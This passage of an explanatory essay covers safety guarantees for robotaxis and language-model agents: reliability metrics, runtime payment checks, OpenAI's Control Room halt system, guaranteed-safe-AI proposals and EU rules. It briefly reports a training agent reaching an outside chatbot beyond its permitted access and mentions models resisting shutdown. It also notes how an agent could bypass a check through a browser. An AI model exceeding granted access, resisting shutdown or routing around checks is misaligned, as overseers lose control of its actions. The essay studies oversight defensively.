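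The second fault concerned closed lanes on freeways. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). On 5 November three more vehicles entered an active closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a different freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety".

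Waymo emphasised that the incidents at the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company also stopped using freeways in its other markets, the second time that year it had halted freeway rides in California. Later in November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once over closed freeway lanes and once because they failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

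Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets, so the company could not use its good record to answer the DMV's concerns about freeways. Freeways have different operating conditions, including higher speeds and workers on foot behind a line of cones. The DMV removed freeways from the permitted conditions without waiting for a crash. A guarantee that the car never enters a closed lane would have addressed the fault directly, although proving it would require tests with many arrangements of cones, signs and lights. A useful second safeguard would be a rule that, after one car makes a mistake, the rest of the fleet must avoid that stretch of road until a person has checked it.

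NHTSA is moving towards requirements of this kind. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A car that fails a test involving school buses or closed lanes should not be on the road, because these situations are common and the correct behaviour is clear.

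### The Cruise crash and its missing sentence

All these statistics depend on companies reporting what happened. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. An engineering review commissioned by Cruise later found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

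Pulling over is normally a sensible response to a minor crash, so the designers had chosen a safe state that was dangerous in this case. The missing guarantee was that after hitting a person, or anything it cannot identify, the car stays still until somebody confirms that nobody is underneath:

G(*contact* → (*still* U *all clear*))

Here *contact* has to mean any impact that might involve a person, not only one that the software has classified as a pedestrian collision.

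Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month and accused it of withholding part of the crash footage. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty under a consent order with NHTSA for failing to report the crash fully. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

A researcher who counted Cruise's crashes from its reports would have correctly recorded this one as a collision with a pedestrian but learned nothing about the fault. A regulator could have caught the omission by requiring the car's raw recordings from shortly before the first impact until someone had secured the scene. To improve the wider statistics, Teoh and colleagues recommend that every operator report its mileage by month, by place and by whether a person was supervising, and that NHTSA stop companies from blacking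 out entire crash descriptions.

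## Software agents built on language models: which promises can be checked

Traffic law defines much of what it means for a robotaxi to do its one job properly, but no comparable law covers the many jobs of an assistant that books trips, pays bills, edits files and writes code. This kind of agent combines a language model, which is a large neural network that produces text, with an ordinary program that connects the model to tools. When a user types, "Book me a cheap hotel near the conference," the program passes the request to the model with a description of each tool. The model responds with a tool call, a short text naming a tool and its inputs, such as a hotel search for 14 to 17 March. The program runs the search, adds the results to the text and passes everything back to the model, which may then call the payment tool. This continues until the model signals that it has finished.

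### Why nobody can write the full specification

To specify the hotel task completely, somebody would have to define "cheap" and "near", then add everything the user takes for granted. For instance, the agent shouldn't book a non-refundable room for a trip that may not happen, or cancel another booking to free up money on the card. The next request might be to tidy a folder or fix a bug, which would have different unstated requirements. The researchers who tested the handover robot could list its requirements because it did one thing, but users can ask a general agent to do anything.

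The agent's environment is just as open-ended. One tool call may change a website and the next a bank account or a company's database, and nobody has a model of all these systems. Proofs about the neural network wouldn't solve this problem, because even a verifier that could handle a network of this size would need a formula for what the user meant.

A supplier therefore can't make a checkable promise that the agent will do what the user wants. Narrower promises can cover how consistently the agent succeeds, which actions it may take and how fast somebody can stop it.

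### Twenty attempts at the same task

A company that has an agent handle refunds will give it much the same task every day, so a single success tells the company little. A more useful measure is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, which researchers write as passᵏ. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) credits the measure to τ-bench, a 2024 set of test tasks for agents. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

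passᵏ = pᵏ

With p = 0.9 and k = 8, the probability that all eight attempts succeed is about 0.43, so an agent that works nine times out of ten will more often than not fail at least one of them.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. For the same agent over eight runs, it is 1 − 0.1⁸, or 99.999999%. This measure suits somebody who can test eight answers and keep one that works, but it doesn't suit refunds, because customers have already received the mistakes.

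The table below gives both measures for recent agents on two benchmarks. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks in real products and gives no credit for a partly correct result. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) runs each of its 507 tasks from business workflows 20 times.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Runs (k) | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-Bench | Kimi-K3 | 3 | 87.6% | 58.8% |
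| E-Bench | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 83.0% | 57.6% |
| Business workflows | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Business workflows | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| Business workflows | GPT-5.2 | 20 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

Claude Opus 5 had the best result for 20 runs, at 47.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 46.9%. Astra ranked only fifth on single runs, at 58.3%.

Astra's two figures are consistent because they are averages over many tasks, while the formula applies to a single task. Applying it to the average would give 0.583 to the power 20, or about 0.002%. If one agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, and another solves every task half of the time, both score 50% on single runs. When a task counts only if it is solved in all eight runs, the first agent still scores 50%, but the second scores 0.4%. Astra is evidently closer to the first agent. So was GPT-4o on τ-bench's retail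 tasks, where it scored 61% on one run and 25% on all eight, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). If every task had been equally hard, the eight-run figure would have been about 2%.

If two agents have the same average success rate, a customer should prefer one that consistently succeeds at some tasks and fails at others to one that might fail at any task on any attempt. A trial can show which tasks the consistent agent handles, and the customer can then use it only for those.

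The 20-run figures are also slightly too high. The researchers raised each task's observed success rate to the power 20, so a task with 19 successes in 20 runs still adds 0.95²⁰, or 36% of a full point. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%, compared with the 11.8% in the table.

Agents seem to do worst when the right decision is to depart from the plan. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) sorts analytical tasks by whether the agent should go ahead, divert or stop. Each agent attempted the 18 tasks that called for diverting three times. Eleven of the 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts, and the best agent had two.

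Software agents are much cheaper to test than robots because engineers can run thousands of copies against a simulated bank overnight. By the 3/p rule, about 3,000 runs without a failure would support a failure rate below one in 1,000 for a particular kind of refund. The count starts again when the supplier changes the model, and the simulated bank has to resemble the real one. In a success rate, an agent that gives up and asks for help counts the same as one that pays a stranger, so the customer needs a separate promise about payments to the wrong person.

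### Checking each action before it runs

Such a promise can be exact. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a small language for rules that a program enforces while the agent works. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement step. Here is an invented rule for payments:

- **Trigger:** the agent is about to call the payment tool.
- **Condition:** the amount is over £200.
- **Enforcement:** hold the call until the user confirms it.

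If the agent finds a room for £180, the program sees the payment call, compares 180 with 200 and lets the call through. If the room costs £640, the program holds the call and shows the user the amount and the recipient. The payment goes ahead only if the user agrees. In temporal logic, the guarantee is

G(*payment over £200* → *confirmed*)

This check sits between the model and its tools, much as the inspection robot's interceptor sat between the navigation software and the wheels. People can rely on the check without understanding the language model. Even if the model misreads the request or invents a hotel, no payment over £200 will go through this tool without confirmation, and an engineer can prove this because the check is only a few lines of code.

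In tests of AgentSpec, the rules prevented unsafe runs in over 90% of cases with code-writing agents. They also stopped every hazardous action by agents that controlled robots, and kept driverless cars within the tested traffic laws every time. The checks added only milliseconds. The rules for the robot agents were less reliable when o1, an OpenAI model, wrote them. About 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazardous actions.

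The guarantee covers only the written rules. If a hotel charges for four nights separately, at £160 each, the agent can spend £640 without asking the user to confirm. The company could add a daily total, but the rule would still allow a £180 room in the wrong city. Confirmation also has limits, because a user who approves 30 requests a day may stop reading them.

The guarantee also covers only actions that pass through the check. If the agent can use a web browser in which the user has saved a card, it can make a purchase there without calling the payment tool, so nothing triggers the rule. The better design is to keep the card details inside the checking program, so that every payment has to go through it. A buyer should ask for a list of all the ways the agent can spend money, delete data or send messages, and for evidence that each passes through a check.

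Some companies add a check that judges actions without a fixed rule. OpenAI's staff generally have to use such a check, Auto-Review, with the company's coding agent, Codex, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Auto-Review refers operations that look dangerous back to the user. Such a check may catch an action that nobody foresaw, but it will sometimes be wrong, so its supplier can promise only a measured error rate. It works well alongside fixed rules that cover the few actions that must never happen.

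### Orders to stop

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company contains its most advanced models from training to release. One safeguard is a central system that can stop a research job. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a job. A monitor examines the model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a problem, it can send the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. When the job next requests output from the model, the computers running the model check the job's permission and reject the request. These computers store recent permissions for a short time, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds that OpenAI is working to remove.

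If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests by default. The inspection robot lacked this safer default. Control Room covers all research jobs that use OpenAI's frontier models. Products for the public have a separate arrangement.

The 35 seconds is a property of a working system, and an inspector could measure it by ordering stops at random times.

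For the public, however, the time between the first wrong action and the stop matters more. On 20 September 2026 an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot, although it should not have had such internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it 3 minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the job. It is unclear how much of that time the company spent deciding. Control Room can shorten only the time between the decision and the stop.

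OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. If each made one tool call every five seconds, an invented figure, they could make 70,000 calls in the 35 seconds before the job stopped. Halting the model's output doesn't reverse those calls. If an agent has booked the flight but not the hotel, the user is left with an incomplete trip. Within one database, engineers can group changes so that either all or none take effect, but an airline and a hotel don't share a database. Somebody has to work out in advance which state is safe, as with the robot that stops beside a radiation source.

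Microsoft has made a different kind of promise, which is so far only a statement of what the company wants. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, sets rules for how the company's own models should behave. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the code bars the models from resisting shutdown. The 37-page document is meant to guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

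Evidence that a model will stop when ordered to would have to come from tests in which testers interrupt it during many different tasks and count how often it continues. Even a long record without failures would be evidence only for situations like those tested. OpenAI's system doesn't depend on the model obeying, because the refusal happens outside the model. A regulator should therefore ask for an external halt first and treat a well-behaved model as a second safeguard.

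### A proof for the whole system

Rules and halt orders restrict an agent but do not show that its plans are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious assurance with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that a violation is impossible or an upper limit on its probability.

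A hypothetical agent orders vaccines for a clinic. The world model consists of two limits: the clinic uses at most 15 doses a day, and a delivery arrives at most 4 days after the order. The specification is that the clinic never runs out of vaccine. Each morning the agent either orders or proposes to wait a day, and the verifier checks the proposal before it takes effect.

Suppose there are 80 doses in the fridge and the agent proposes to wait until tomorrow to order. At least 65 will be left tomorrow. The clinic could use up to 60 more before the delivery arrives, so at least 5 would remain, and the verifier accepts the plan. With 70 doses, only 55 might be left tomorrow, fewer than the 60 the clinic could need, so the verifier rejects the plan and a simple backup program orders today. The agent can be a language model of any size because the proof concerns only the stock, the demand and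 the delivery time.

The world model can also contain probabilities. If demand exceeds 15 doses on at most one day in 1,000, the chance that this happens on at least one of the five days before the delivery is at most 0.5%. If deliveries arrive on time, the clinic's chance of running out is also at most 0.5%.

Now suppose the world model is wrong because an outbreak raises demand to 20 doses a day. The 80 doses would have lasted just until a delivery ordered today arrived. Because the agent waited, only 60 are left tomorrow, and they run out a day before a delivery ordered then arrives, even though the proof contained no error.

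### Does an adequate world model exist?

Critics object that this will happen constantly, because nobody has an adequate model of the world. The vaccine agent needs two numbers, but an agent that writes emails for a manager would need a model of how colleagues, customers and competitors respond. No equations exist for that, and a proof based on poor equations could be worse than no proof if people trusted it.

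Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model need not be complete, and that how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will work. A guarantee that the clinic never runs out doesn't require a model of the staff's conversations. Where details are uncertain, the model should allow for more outcomes than are likely. The framework also permits several world models at once, in which case a plan must be safe under each.

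If the model's assumptions are so cautious that they set no limit on demand, no amount of stock is sufficient, and the verifier rejects every plan. The more freedom an agent has, the sooner its designers run into this problem.

Another reply is to detect when the mathematical model stops fitting. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan of a British research programme, includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the model and report inconsistencies. On the first day of the outbreak, such a monitor would detect that the clinic had used 20 doses, more than the model's maximum of 15. An urgent order might then arrive in time, but a warning about a payment to the wrong account would come too late.

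Verification is also easier in domains that people have already made precise. A computer program follows the rules of its programming language, so engineers can model it far more accurately than they can model a clinic. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

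The objection therefore holds against a single guarantee for an agent that may do anything for anyone. It is much weaker against guarantees for one job with few variables or for the software around the agent. The payment check is a modest example, because its world model only has to include the amount, the confirmation and the fact that there is no other way to access the money.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

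The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, has been testing these ideas since mid-2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a verifier like the one in the vaccine example.

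In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of its Safeguarded AI programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple, who then led the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon be developed without its funding. ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools that AI systems and people can use to write models, specifications and proofs.

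By May 2026 Nora Ammann had taken over the programme. She writes in her plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

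The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its funding for tools is fully committed, but some money for applications remains. The change of course leaves a general agent behind a gatekeeper as a distant goal, though it does not refute the original proposal. The choice of cybersecurity also fits the strongest reply to the world-model objection, because the models are most accurate for software.

### Cheap proofs and difficult specifications

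Until recently, formal verification was limited to small programs because writing proofs took so much labour, but AI agents are quickly reducing that labour. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic published the proof in September 2026. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) presents a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Agents directed by the company's staff took 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

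Nobody has to trust the agents that wrote these proofs, because a small checking program examines every step. Dalrymple adds that a proof is harder to cheat on than a set of tests, since it has to cover all cases. This could make it practical for engineers to verify much more software.

The mathematicians had an advantage, however, because they began with a short statement whose meaning people have agreed on for centuries. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Nobody has an equally short, agreed statement of what a good travel assistant must do.

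It is easy to get a specification wrong, even for a simple program. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a program that sorts a list of names, with a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name and returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will accept the proof. The engineer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same names as the input. The verified formula for the home robot's medicine reminder had the same kind of fault as the engineer's first requirement.

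Ammann argues that as AI writes more of the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People therefore need to examine these most closely. Her programme is funding tools that would help, for example by showing an author surprising cases that a draft specification allows. An engineer who saw the empty list would correct the requirement at once.

AI can suggest better specifications, but it can't settle whose preferences they should reflect. Whether £200 is the right limit depends on who bears the loss. For a clinic's vaccine stock, someone has to weigh the risk of running out against the cost of expired doses. Ammann's plan leaves these questions to the people affected and includes research on how to combine their views. The plan also raises a practical problem for regulators, because a supplier who submits a proof must give them good reason to believe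 that the proof applies to the version of the system on sale.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act does not require proofs of this kind. Most of its duties concern what companies do, and they take effect in stages.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose AI models to document them and give information to businesses that build on them. Stricter duties apply to the most powerful models, which the Act presumes are those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their makers must assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models against theft, report serious incidents and test the models, including with deliberate attacks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Since then, agents that deal directly with people have also generally had to be designed so that people know they are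 dealing with an AI.

According to Fortune (2026), the Act requires frontier companies to adopt a policy for managing severe risks. OpenAI already had a voluntary one, its Preparedness Framework, and has since written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties. In September 2026 the company went further and argued that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier training by reinforcement learning continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

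The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, come closest to the promises in this section. Suppliers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, keep automatic logs and provide a stop button or similar control that lets a person halt the system in a safe state. The original text applied these rules from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses like these and no later than August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery.

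An agent that books hotels would not normally count as high-risk, so the Act does not require its supplier to publish how often 20 bookings in a row succeed, or to put a check in front of the payment tool. For now, customers who want those promises will have to ask for them in the contract.
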